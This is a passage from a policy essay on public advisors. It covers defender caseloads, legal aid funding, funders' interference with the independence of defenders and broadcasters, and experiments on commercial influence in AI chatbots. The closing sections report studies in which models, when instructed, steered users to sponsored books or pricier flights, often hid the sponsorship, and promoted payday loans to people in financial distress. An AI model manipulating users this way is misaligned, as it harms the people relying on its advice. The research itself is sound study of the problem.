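From 2010, the state paid for more lawyers in New York City's defender offices so that each office's average caseload could meet the 1973 limits. Brooklyn's two offices went from 196 lawyers to 282 between 2009 and 2014 while their number of cases barely changed, so the average caseload fell by 29 percent. Lawyers reported having more time for clients and preparation, and most of the felony judges who took part in a focus group said representation had improved. But the offices also nearly doubled their investigators, from 12 to 23, and sent three times as many clients to immigration specialists, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of lighter caseloads. Labriola and colleagues also did not measure convictions or sentences.

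Comparisons of heavily and lightly loaded offices can mislead, because places that underfund their defenders may also have harsher judges. *Making Gideon Count?* finds that higher caseloads for defenders and their support staff are associated with worse results in felony cases, with mixed evidence on whether they widen racial gaps. Mahler (2025), in *The Impact of Working Conditions on Productivity*, tries to isolate the causal effect by using strict case-assignment rules in two states, which left some lawyers busier than others. Another paper, listed on the website of the National Association for Public Defense (NAPD), takes a similar approach with data from three counties. According to its abstract, systematic evidence of how excessive workloads affect defendants is lacking.

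The evidence is better on the effect of having no lawyer at a given moment. Anwar and two co-authors ran a field experiment in Pittsburgh that put a public defender in some initial bail hearings. The defender's presence reduced money bail and detention, though rearrests for theft rose in the short term. So it is well established that a lawyer can make a difference, and very likely that overload reduces what lawyers do, but it is still uncertain how much harm each extra case causes.

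### When the lawyers run out

Washington's Supreme Court set new caseload limits without waiting for that evidence. The limits of 47 felony or 120 misdemeanour credits took effect in January 2026, replacing limits of 150 felonies and 300 to 400 misdemeanours. Credits weight cases by difficulty. Under the weights that King County's defenders use, stealing a car counts as 1 and most homicides as 7, so a lawyer could take 47 car thefts or six homicides a year. The court encourages weighting but does not require it.

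Local governments have up to ten years to comply. Under the Washington Supreme Court's *In the Matter of the Standards for Indigent Defense* (2025), they must close at least a tenth of the gap each year, which lowers the felony maximum by 10.3 credits, and caseloads may not rise in the meantime. King County planned to reach 47 credits by 2027, according to NAPD's *King County Public Defense*. The counties' association called the limits unattainable for lack of money and lawyers, as reported in The Daily Herald's *Washington's Supreme Court slashes public defender caseload limits*. Counties spent about $240 million on public defence in 2025, to which the state added $6 million, and their association expects the cost to reach $471 million by 2032. It has sued the state for more money. A non-profit firm that has handled about 40 percent of the state's public defence appeals may close at the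 end of 2026 because it lacks a new contract, according to Sundberg (2026), in *'Unfathomable Disaster' Looms Following Public Defender Pay Dispute*.

A caseload cap protects clients who have a lawyer, but it leaves other people without one unless the government hires more lawyers. *Public Defender Shortage Leaves Indigent Defendants Waiting Months for Lawyers* (Ford, 2026) reports that people across the United States are waiting in jail for days, weeks or months because no lawyer is available.

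Massachusetts had a sudden shortage of defense lawyers in May 2025, when many private lawyers in the Boston area stopped taking poor defendants' cases because the state paid only $65 an hour in the lower courts. Private lawyers handle about 80 percent of these cases statewide. In July a judge of the state's highest court issued emergency rules requiring courts to release anyone who had spent seven days in custody without a lawyer and to dismiss cases after 45 days without one, though prosecutors could bring the charges again. The legislature then agreed to raise the rate by $20 over two years and to pay for hundreds more salaried defenders.

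Oregon's shortage lasted for years, and in February 2025 the state had 4,117 defendants without a lawyer. The number fell to 1,104 by the end of August 2026, according to *Oregon public defense backlog drops 66%, Governor Kotek says* (Merison, 2026), and has since fallen to 787. The state had increased the budget by 14.8 percent, but its Supreme Court had also ruled in February 2026 that courts must dismiss cases when the state can't provide a lawyer in time, and dismissals lower the number too. State auditors have now found that Oregon's public defence agency can't tell whether its lawyers do the work they bill for, or do it well, according to OPB's *Oregon Public Defense Commission has more work to do, audit says* (2026). The courts and the governor responded to the number of people without a lawyer, but nobody had a comparable number for poor representation.

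### People whom civil legal aid turns away

Civil legal aid offices can refuse clients and often do. The Legal Services Corporation's *Justice Gap* report (2022) found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of the civil legal problems that affected them substantially. They sought legal help for only about a quarter of these problems, and the organisations the Corporation funds turned away about half of the requests they received.

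In England and Wales, the number of people receiving publicly funded help with benefits fell from about 83,000 in 2012–13, the last year before Parliament's cuts took effect, to about 440 in 2016–17, according to official figures that the *Guardian* reported in 2018. The National Audit Office, in *Government's Management of Legal Aid* (2024), calculated that total legal aid spending fell by 28 percent in real terms over the decade to 2022–23. It also found that the Ministry of Justice did not know whether everyone entitled to legal aid could get it. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers, has estimated that 3.6 million adults a year don't get the legal help they need with a dispute.

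If all these people could reach a public AI advisor, they would bring it a very large number of questions, including ones they would never have taken to a lawyer.

### What counts as a caseload for an AI advisor

An AI model can run at all hours, and its operator can run as many copies as it has chips for. The model's caseload is the number of questions that a fixed amount of money, computing and staff time has to cover. When demand grows faster than the budget, the operator can make users wait, limit how much they may ask, or keep answering everyone but use less computing for each answer.

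Companies already ration their free services like this. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, people on ChatGPT's free plan could send it ten messages every five hours before a smaller model took over, and paying customers could send more. A public service that didn't rank users by what they pay could still give everyone the smaller model.

The man with the bad back would notice a queue or a message limit, but he would find it much harder to tell that the advisor had read the refusal letter and skipped the medical file. This is the same problem as in Oregon, and it could be worse with software, which can't complain to a judge as an overworked lawyer can. Gross's remedy would be easy to apply here, since the service could state with each answer which model produced it and which documents the model had read.

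A public body could also set a better workload standard for an AI than anyone has for lawyers. It could run several hundred past cases with known correct answers through different models, with different amounts of computing, to see where extra spending stops improving the advice. Researchers can't test lawyers this way, because a defender can't handle the same case once in 14 hours and again in 35.

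### The cost of passing people to a human

AI companies charge developers by the token, which is a word or part of one. At launch, GPT-5 cost outside developers $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At that price, an answer that drew on 5,000 tokens of official guidance and took 1,500 tokens to work out and write would cost about 2 US cents, or a little under 2 pence. Adding a 150-page medical file, perhaps 100,000 tokens, and allowing 5,000 tokens for the answer would raise the cost to about 14 pence. Websites, security and testing cost extra.

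Some users of an AI advisor will need a person, because the facts are in dispute, the deadline is tomorrow or they can't manage the form. If an AI answer costs a, a human referral costs h, and the advisor refers a share r of questions, the average cost per question is a + rh. Suppose an AI answer costs 2 pence, a referral costs £25 (enough for perhaps 45 minutes with a trained adviser), and 5 percent of questions need one. The average is then £0.02 + 0.05 × £25 = £1.27, so £10 million would cover about 7.9 million questions, compared with 500 million if none needed a referral.

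| AI answer | Share referred | Cost of a referral | Average cost per question | Questions covered by £10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p | None | – | 2p | 500 million |
| 2p | 1% | £25 | 27p | 37 million |
| 2p | 5% | £25 | £1.27 | 7.9 million |
| 14p | 5% | £25 | £1.39 | 7.2 million |
| 2p | 5% | £157 | £7.87 | 1.3 million |

The £25 is an assumption, probably a low one for legal problems. For years the Legal Aid Agency paid firms a fixed £157 for initial help with a housing case, which is the figure in the last row.

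If 5 percent of users are referred to staff at £25 each, referrals take up more than 98 percent of the budget, so it makes little sense to save money on the model. Having the model read the whole file for every user would multiply the model's cost by seven but reduce capacity by less than a tenth. It would pay for itself if the better answers cut referrals from 5 percent to 4.5 percent.

By the same arithmetic, each referral the operator avoids saves enough money for another 1,250 AI answers, which gives it a strong reason to refer too few people. If a ministry judged the service by the number of questions it answered, the easiest way to improve the result would be to instruct the model to handle hard cases itself. The people it failed would then be counted as helped. To detect this, someone would have to find out what happened to a sample of users who were never referred.

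The operator could also keep its own costs down by sending people to existing legal aid offices. But in the United States those offices already turn away about half the requests they get, so many users would be referred to someone who couldn't see them. Hiring its own advisers would help only if the operator hired enough. If 5 percent of 7.9 million questions led to referrals, there would be about 390,000 of them. At 45 minutes each, they would occupy roughly 180 full-time advisers, based on Washington's 1,650-hour year. If twice as many referrals arrived as the staff could handle, the queue would grow by a day's work every day. A claimant who joined it two months after the service opened would wait another two months, which is about as long as the man with the bad back has to appeal (60 days).

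## Legal and historical evidence on independence from funders

An advisor is independent of its funder if it can give advice that costs or embarrasses the funder without suffering for it. A government can weaken an advisor by understaffing it, without giving instructions about any particular case. It can also dismiss the head of the service, forbid certain arguments, or close the service. Public defenders have long faced this problem because the state pays them to oppose it in court.

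### The lawyer as the state's adversary

In 1979 Martha Shepard, a salaried lawyer for Polk County, Iowa, asked the state's Supreme Court to let her withdraw from Russell Dodson's appeal against a robbery conviction because she thought the appeal was frivolous. The court agreed and dismissed the appeal. Dodson sued her under a federal statute that lets people claim damages from anyone who violates their rights "under color of" state law, meaning while using the state's authority.

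In *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Dodson by eight votes to one, holding that a public defender doing a lawyer's ordinary work for a client does not act for the state. Apart from the source of her pay, Shepard, his public defender, had the same relationship with him as any lawyer has with a client. The majority relied on the profession's rules, which forbid lawyers to let whoever pays them direct their judgment, and on the state's constitutional duty to respect a defender's independence.

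Dodson compared Shepard to doctors in state hospitals and prisons, whom the Court had treated as acting for the state. The majority answered that those doctors take on the mission of the institution that employs them, while a public defender's job is to oppose the state. A chatbot run by a benefits agency would be closer to a prison doctor, and neither protection the majority relied on would cover it.

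The ruling also protects clients less than it seems to. Because the law treats defenders as loyal to their clients, a client who suspects otherwise can't normally sue under this statute, but can still claim malpractice or challenge the conviction. In *Tower v. Glover* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed such suits against defenders accused of conspiring with state officials, but few clients could prove a conspiracy.

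Justice Harry Blackmun, the lone dissenter, thought the majority underestimated the county's influence. The county fixed the office's pay and staffing and decided who was poor enough to qualify, so in effect it set each lawyer's caseload. The office also had to report every year to the judges, the state's attorney general and the county board, and Blackmun expected it to be wary of antagonising them. The majority accepted that state decisions could affect caseloads but did not think this made the lawyer the state's agent. Both views can be right, since the county influenced how much time Shepard could spend on Dodson's appeal even though he had no evidence that anyone told her to drop it.

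The American Bar Association's *ABA Ten Principles of a Public Defense Delivery System* (2023) tries to deal with that kind of influence. The association, which represents US lawyers, recommends that a nonpartisan board oversee each public defence service. Different branches of government would share the appointments, perhaps with bar groups, law schools and organisations that represent clients. Judges, prosecutors, police and current defenders would not sit on the board, and members would serve staggered terms. Nobody would be able to remove the chief defender or staff without good cause, and judges and elected officials would not choose the lawyer for a particular case.

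Under the principles, the defence should also have at least as many resources as the prosecution, and defence lawyers should not be paid flat fees. An overloaded office must take steps to reduce its workload, which can include refusing new cases. Courts can enforce some of these rules. In 2012, Missouri's Supreme Court held that a judge could not appoint a public defender after the office had declared itself full. But the principles are recommendations, and a state that ignores them faces no automatic penalty.

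### Judges who choose the defence

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, elected judges appoint most of the lawyers who defend poor people in their courts, and the judges are supposed to rotate through a list. *Pay to Play?* (Sukhatme and Jenkins, 2021) matched 290,633 felony cases from 2005 to 2018 with records of donations to the judges' election campaigns. About a quarter of the 772 appointed lawyers had donated to at least one judge's campaign.

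Lawyers who had donated to a judge received an average of 52.93 cases from that judge, compared with 24.13 for lawyers who had not. Donors earned about as much per case as non-donors, so their extra income came from getting more cases. Each dollar donated was associated with $27.95 in fees, which is probably an underestimate because reliable fee records covered only 2014 to 2018. One lawyer gave a judge $9,000 and received at least 1,974 cases from him. That lawyer had missed the same kind of deadline for two clients on death row, both of whom Texas later executed.

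Sukhatme and Jenkins compared how the same lawyers fared with different judges and found that donors got more cases from the judges they had donated to than from the others. This suggests that donors don't get more cases simply because they are better or better-known lawyers. Donations also clustered around the time a lawyer joined the list, which looks like an entry fee. In 54.7 percent of lawyer-judge pairs with a donation, the first gift came between the year the lawyer became eligible and three years later. The timing isn't conclusive, because a gift in the third year could be thanks for cases already received, but in either case the lawyer has a reason to keep the judge happy.

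Clients of lawyers who donated did no better than other lawyers' clients. Donors won a dismissal, reduced charge or acquittal on 37.01 percent of charges, compared with 37.45 percent for other lawyers, and their clients' sentences were 18 to 34 days longer after adjustment. Unrecorded differences between cases could explain gaps that small. Sukhatme and Jenkins suspect that donors did slightly worse because they had so many cases.

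Judges might also want things other than donations from lawyers. Robert Fickman, a Houston defence lawyer quoted in the study, said some lawyers seemed to get appointments for their ability to "move the docket", or finish cases quickly. Campaign records would not show that a lawyer had pleased a judge in this way.

The county had an alternative, a public defender's office that opened around 2010, but it handled less than 3 percent of the cases in the study. The Texas Center for Justice and Equity (2021) later reported that the office could take up to 20 percent of the district courts' appointments and that many judges still did not use it to capacity. The Center campaigns for reform, and Jenkins worked for it under its earlier name, so the two sources are not wholly separate, but the judges' choices are public record. A public option can get little work if the people who refer clients to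 it prefer someone else.

### Dismissing the chief defender

In February 2011 New Mexico's governor fired the state's chief public defender, Hugh Dangler, a week after he had testified at budget hearings, according to *New Mexico's independent state commission is a "complete game changer"* by the Sixth Amendment Center, a non-profit that studies public defence. The Center explains in *New Mexico voters to decide fate of public defender independence* that if a governor proposes too small a budget, a chief who serves at the governor's pleasure must either accept it or publicly oppose someone who can fire them.

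Voters changed this in 2012. The *New Mexico Constitution* now makes the defender's department an independent agency and requires a commission to appoint its chief. Under the *2014 New Mexico Statutes*, the governor chooses only one of the eleven commissioners, while the chief justice and the dean of the state university's law school choose three each. In 2016 the new chief refused cases in one county because his lawyers already had too many, and a judge held him in contempt. He stayed in office because the commission protected his job, but it could not give him more lawyers.

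Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, had no such commission. In February 2020 its public defender's office told the state Supreme Court in a brief that the county set bail in hearings without lawyers and without considering what people could pay. The county made the office withdraw the brief eight days later and then fired the chief defender, Dean Beer, and his deputy, Keisha Hudson, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fired public defenders sue, alleging Montgomery County retaliated for bail practice criticism* (2020). In its letter to Beer, the county mentioned the brief but also accused the two of misusing resources by having interns search police officers' social media for racist posts, an accusation Hudson called a pretext.

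Both sued the county, which argued that Beer had written as an employee and so had no free-speech protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Beer v. Montgomery County*. A federal judge let the main claims against the county go ahead, and the parties settled in 2021, before any court had decided why the county fired him. Hudson later ran the Defender Association of Philadelphia, the non-profit whose murder cases Anderson and Heaton studied. Benjamin Lerner, who ran it for 15 years, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had "never experienced anything like that", even under Frank Rizzo, the city's combative mayor in the 1970s.

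In Louisiana, a board hired the state's local chief defenders for nearly two decades, until the governor and the state public defender, Rémy Starns, won a change in the law in 2024, as O'Donoghue reported for the Louisiana Illuminator. The next year Starns declined to renew the contracts of five local chiefs, none of whom had received a bad performance review. They said he was punishing them for criticising him, and also accused him of discriminating against women, which he denied. He gave no reason for his decision and said the law did not require one.

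The board could still intervene, but six of its nine members resigned in the weeks before the vote. It then upheld the removals five to four, according to WWNO's *With brand new members, Louisiana board votes to oust local lead public defenders* (2025). All five members in the majority had joined within the previous month, and three were attending their first meeting. Four of the chiefs have since sued, according to WBRZ's *Four sue head of state public defender board* (2025).

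### When a dismissal might be justified

Oregon's history is harder to judge. In 2022 its chief justice, Martha Walters, wanted the public defence commission to fire the agency's director, Steve Singer. When the commission deadlocked, she removed all nine members, then reappointed five and added four others. The new commission fired Singer two days later. He called this a frontal attack on the independence of public defence (VanderHart and Wilson, 2022, *The head of Oregon's public defense system is fired*). Walters and others said he had bullied staff, offended legislators and produced no workable plan for the hundreds of defendants without lawyers. Many defenders around the state supported him.

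Oregon moved the agency from the judicial to the executive branch in January 2025. That April the governor, Tina Kotek, fired the next director, Jessica Kampfe, because more than 4,000 defendants still had no lawyer (Wilson and Dake (2025), in *Kotek fires head of troubled Oregon public defense agency*). By December her replacement, Ken Sanchagrin, had cut that number by 32 percent, according to Dake (2026) in *Oregon governor chooses new head of public defense agency*.

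So political control can make a failing service work better. A board that nobody could overrule might have protected Kampfe while thousands of people waited for lawyers. However, Sanchagrin also worked with prosecutors to resolve minor charges quickly and paid lawyers extra to take more cases. Both measures reduce the number of people without lawyers but could encourage hurried pleas.

These cases can't show how often funders interfere. Reporters cover chief defenders who lose their jobs in public disputes, and lawsuits leave documents behind, but offices that run for years without trouble get little attention, so a collection of cases makes conflict look more common than it is. It also misses chiefs who avoid conflict by keeping quiet, like those in California who hadn't tried to slow new appointments because they feared budget cuts. An office may have no disputes because its funder is tolerant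 or because its chief is afraid to object.

### The Legal Services Corporation

Civil legal aid in the United States began receiving federal money in 1965, through an agency in the president's office. California Rural Legal Assistance, a federally funded group that represented farm workers, sued the state and stopped some of Governor Ronald Reagan's cuts to medical care for the poor. Reagan vetoed its grant in 1970. Three judges from other states investigated his accusations against the group and found them baseless, and the grant resumed.

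Congress created the Legal Services Corporation in 1974 partly to keep political disputes away from legal aid lawyers. The president appoints its eleven board members with the Senate's consent, and no more than six may belong to one party. The local organisations that the Corporation funds have their own boards, and the statute forbids the Corporation to interfere with a lawyer's professional duties to a client. A president who disliked a lawsuit therefore could not order an official to drop it. Congress did limit the lawyers' independence from the start by barring work on most abortion and school desegregation cases.

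After becoming president in 1981, Reagan asked Congress to abolish the Legal Services Corporation and appointed critics of legal aid to its board. Congress kept the Corporation but cut its budget by a quarter. In 1996 a new Republican majority cut the budget from $400 million to $278 million and added many restrictions. Organisations that took the Corporation's money could no longer bring class actions (suits on behalf of everyone in the same position), lobby in most circumstances, or represent many groups of immigrants or prisoners in lawsuits. The restrictions covered all of an organisation's work, even work funded by private donations.

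Under one restriction, a funded lawyer could help an individual claim welfare benefits but could not challenge the law behind a refusal. The lawyer could argue that the agency had misread the claimant's file, but not that its rule conflicted with a federal statute or the Constitution. If such a conflict came up during a case, the lawyer had to withdraw.

The Supreme Court struck down that restriction by five votes to four in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001). Governments may usually choose the message they pay for, but Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority and citing *Polk County*, reasoned that a legal aid lawyer speaks for the client, not the government. He objected that Congress was paying for lawyers while keeping arguments it disliked from judges. He also worried that neither the court nor the client could be sure that a lawyer working under the restriction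 had raised every important point.

Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that the restriction silenced nobody. He argued that Congress had no duty to fund these cases, and that a client whose lawyer withdrew was no worse off than if the programme had never existed. This argument is stronger for a client who knows what the lawyer can't say and can find another lawyer. Someone who mistakes a partial answer for a complete one may be worse off than someone who got no answer and kept looking.

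*Velazquez* did not require Congress to fund legal aid, and it left the other restrictions in place. Federal appeals courts later upheld the rules on class actions and on keeping separately funded work in separate organisations. In 2009, Congress lifted a ban on claiming lawyers' fees from losing opponents. If the agency refused the man with the bad back under an unlawful rule, a legal aid lawyer could now challenge the rule in his case, but could not bring a class action for the thousands of others it had harmed.

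President Donald Trump's first-term budgets proposed closing the Corporation, but Congress increased its funding. In 2025 he proposed closing it again. A House subcommittee offered $300 million, a little over half of the existing $560 million, while senators proposed a small increase. The law enacted in January 2026 provided $540 million. The Corporation funds offices in every state, and bar associations and large law firms lobby for it each year. These have probably protected it better than the design of its board has.

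### A public tax service that competed and closed

Most Americans pay a company or an accountant to help with their tax returns. In 2002 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, agreed not to offer its own online filing service if software companies provided a free one to people with lower incomes. Few eligible people used the companies' free versions, and reporters at ProPublica found that Intuit, which makes TurboTax, had hidden its free version from search engines. The IRS dropped its promise at the end of 2019.

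The IRS opened its own tax-filing service, Direct File, in 12 states in 2024. It was a simple public advisor: users answered questions about their income, and the service worked out their returns. The IRS accepted about 141,000 returns through Direct File that year and about 297,000 in 2025, when the service covered 25 states. In a government survey of users after the first season, 90 percent of respondents rated it excellent or above average.

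The software companies and many Republicans opposed Direct File. They said the tax collector should not also advise taxpayers, because it gains when people miss a deduction. A benefits agency that advised claimants would have the same conflict, and outsiders would find its advice on whether to appeal harder to check than a tax calculation. Opponents also objected to the cost, which the Treasury put at about $138 for each return accepted in 2025, much more than many people pay for commercial software. Much of that went on building and running a new service, so the cost per return would have fallen with more users, but nobody can now find out by how much.

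In November 2025 the IRS told the states that Direct File would not return for the next tax season. Congress had never passed a law requiring the service, so the administration could close it on its own, and satisfied users had no right to keep it. Some of the work survived because the IRS had already published most of the code for anyone to reuse.

### Broadcasters that criticise their paymasters

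Public broadcasters face a similar difficulty, since they report on the politicians who set their budgets. In *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* (2010), the political scientist Chris Hanretty compared the legal protections of 36 broadcasters. He measured independence in practice by how often the chief executive changed and how often a change came soon after a new government took office. Broadcasters with stronger legal protections, such as fixed terms and limits on who could appoint or dismiss their leaders, tended to be more independent.

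The measure can overstate independence, because a chief executive who pleases every government will also keep the job. Countries that respect journalists may also be the ones that pass protective laws, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the laws. In *Public Broadcasting and Political Interference* (2011), Hanretty also gives weight to professional habits. Broadcasters resisted pressure better where journalists already had shared standards and could point to a written rule when a politician complained.

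A parliamentary majority can undo a law that protects a public broadcaster's independence. From 2006, Spain required a two-thirds vote in parliament to choose the head of its public broadcaster, so the government and opposition had to agree. In 2012 a new government lowered the requirement to an absolute majority by decree. Germany has stronger protection because its constitutional court treats adequate funding as part of the freedom of broadcasting. An expert commission recommends the fee that households pay, and the state parliaments may depart from that recommendation only for limited reasons. In 2021, after one state blocked an increase, the court imposed it.

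The United States funded public broadcasting through a corporation much like the one for legal aid. From 1967 the Corporation for Public Broadcasting passed federal money to local stations, under a law that forbade federal officials to control it. Congress also set its budget two years ahead, so that a politician angry about a programme could not cut the money at once. In 2025 President Trump tried to remove three of its board members and ordered it to stop funding the national networks NPR and PBS. The Corporation resisted, but in July Congress took back about $1.1 billion that it had already promised for the next two years. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 48, under a procedure that does not let a minority block it. The Corporation began closing within weeks and voted to dissolve itself in January 2026.

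NPR and PBS kept broadcasting because most of their money came from other sources. Some rural stations had relied on federal grants for more than half their income and had much less other funding.

### Which protections held

Funders in these cases interfered in four main ways, and a protection against one often did nothing about another.

| Means of interference | Protections that held | Protections that failed |
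|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | New Mexico's commission, with appointments split among several institutions | Boards that lost or changed most of their members just before a vote, in Oregon and Louisiana |
| Budget | Germany's constitutional court; allies in Congress, for legal aid | Two-year advance funding for US public broadcasting |
| Limits on subjects | The lawyer's duty to the client, enforced in *Velazquez* | The same duty, when lawyers challenged the ban on class actions |
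| Abolition | A founding statute and political support, for legal aid | Popularity with users, for Direct File |

The protections that held usually gave another institution the power to refuse. Germany's court could overrule a parliament, and a governor of New Mexico who wants to replace the chief defender has to persuade commissioners whom others chose. Louisiana's board formally had a similar power, but that power depended on nine members keeping their seats. Lawsuits after a dismissal gave less protection. Beer's settlement came almost a year after he lost his job, and his office had withdrawn its brief long before.

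Abolition is the hardest threat to guard against, since a legislature can generally repeal what it created. Other income helps a service survive, as it helped NPR, but an advisor that raised money from users or sponsors would have some of the same conflicts of interest as a commercial one.

It would be much easier to restrict what an AI advisor can discuss than what lawyers can. Congress had to pass a public law to restrict legal aid lawyers in 1996, and lawyers who thought it betrayed their clients challenged it in the Supreme Court. A chatbot's operator could add one line to its instructions telling it not to question whether a benefit rule is lawful. A benefits claimant with a bad back would still get a fluent answer about his medical file, and no lawyer would have to withdraw from his case and tell him why.

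## Experiments on commercial influence in AI advice

A company can change its chatbot's advice as easily as a government can, for example by adding an instruction to favour a sponsor. When researchers added such instructions, the advice changed a great deal. OpenAI, which now sells advertising in ChatGPT, says that ads don't influence the chatbot's answers. The experiments don't contradict this, because they tested how models respond to instructions to favour a sponsor, not whether companies give such instructions.

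### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Education plans. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. Anthropic said the same month that its assistant, Claude, would stay ad-free. Whether someone sees ads therefore depends partly on what they can pay, and someone poor enough to claim Supplemental Security Income is unlikely to have a Plus subscription.

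By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and the ads were available in 89 countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this is still less than a dollar a year per user. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion in ad revenue in 2030 from 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 each. An advisor's incentive to steer its users, small today, could therefore be much larger in four years.

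OpenAI chooses ads to match the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, their earlier chats. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one language model reads the conversation and nominates ads, and an auction decides which appear and what they cost. Another model writes a neutral introduction. The ad goes below the answer, and the models and code that select it are separate from those that write the answer. Advertisers don't see the chats.

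If that account is accurate, an advertiser can't pay to change a sentence in an answer. OpenAI could still let advertising affect the answers indirectly, by keeping whichever version of the answering model earned more from ads. Nobody has shown that OpenAI does this, but outsiders would find it very hard to detect. Independent research on the ads is only beginning. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examine who sees the ads, not whether the ads affect the advice.

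During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". A question about appealing a disability decision might count as health or as paperwork, and a claims company would have good reason to bid for the ad space under it.

In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them apart from ChatGPT's own answers, according to Choi (2026) in the Korean news site iNews24. But the user still moves from an advisor to a business's sales agent within the same app.

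### Choosing a book with a sponsored chatbot

The best evidence on how a sponsored chatbot can affect people's choices comes from two experiments at Princeton University. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue, and they could keep the one they chose. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse on average than the rest, and an impartial advisor would have led people to one about 20 percent of the time.

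Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The chatbot's instructions and what the participants knew also varied.

| Condition | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Placed near the top, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
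| Chat, placement only | Shown first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Model told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | Model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

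Moving from search to chat made little difference on its own, but instructing the model to persuade cut the share of people choosing an unsponsored book from 73.2 percent with neutral chat to 38.8 percent. If the instruction put nobody off a sponsored book, it changed the choice of nearly half the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored one. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

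Only 22.3 percent of people in the persuasion condition reported any bias, and only 14.6 percent did when the chatbot hid its intent to persuade. Those who noticed could usually identify the books the chatbot had pushed. Hiding the intent also made the chatbot less persuasive, so a company that did this to avoid complaints would lose some sales.

The labels lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the steering in place. This limited effect agrees with the experiments on human advisors who disclosed their commissions.

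Whether the persuasion harmed anyone is less clear. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions and by 1 point after search. Some people evidently resented the steering, though most who had first kept their book still did. Choosing between novels is also a matter of taste, with little at stake. Someone deciding whether to appeal a decision has much more to lose and might be more careful, but would find it harder to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

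Of the five conditions, the neutral chat is probably the closest to ChatGPT's ordinary ads, which appear below an answer that OpenAI says is independent, though none of the conditions reproduces them exactly. Placement had little effect in the neutral chat. Sponsored Agents look more like the labelled persuasion condition if businesses instruct them to sell. More than half of the participants in that condition chose what the sponsor wanted, despite a warning and a label.

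### Flights and payday loans

Salvi and colleagues told their models to persuade. Wu and colleagues (2026) were less direct in *Ads in AI Chatbots? An Analysis of How Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts of Interest*. They told a model that it was a booking assistant for a travel site that had sponsorship agreements with certain airlines. A simulated user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one from another airline for $500 to $700. Most of the 23 models tested recommended the expensive flight often, and possibly more than half the time.

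In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of them open-weight. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 percent for a small Microsoft model to 81 percent for an Alibaba model. A traveller who followed this advice would lose about $350 on average, assuming fares in the middle of each price range. When the user had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked to book it, the models brought up the sponsored one 42 percent of the time. In 72 percent of those replies, they didn't make the sponsorship clear.

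These rates are rough. Maier and colleagues ran each test 100 times per model and used another AI model to judge most of the answers. They found that small technical choices the original paper didn't describe could change a result by tens of percentage points. At first, for instance, they gave the judging model too little room to finish its reasoning, and the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7 percent. The two OpenAI models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also old. But the main finding held up in a mostly different set of models, so it doesn't depend on one company's training.

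They also found a defence that takes the user only a couple of sentences, or about thirty tokens. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the rate fell from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent for the open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero for the OpenAI models. The request may work because it doesn't contradict the operator's instructions, but leaves the model with few arguments for the expensive flight once it has written both prices side by side.

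The man with the bad back could also ask for a table of everything he could do about the refusal, with the deadline and likely cost of each option. But he would be relying on the chatbot to include the appeal. The travel models were given exactly two flights, whereas his chatbot could leave an option out, and a table can't correct for that. Most people also won't think to ask for a table, since fewer than a quarter of the book buyers noticed anything wrong. A public operator could solve this second problem by putting the request in the advisor's standing instructions, so that everyone gets the table first.

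Harmful products were an exception. In another test, the operator told the model to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted the loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The scoring looked for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also count a warning as promotion, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare. Maier and colleagues expect neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites to prevent such promotion, and think the models need safer training. Unlike someone choosing between two similar flights, a person desperate for money may not know that there is anything to compare.

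### Evidence from ordinary conversations

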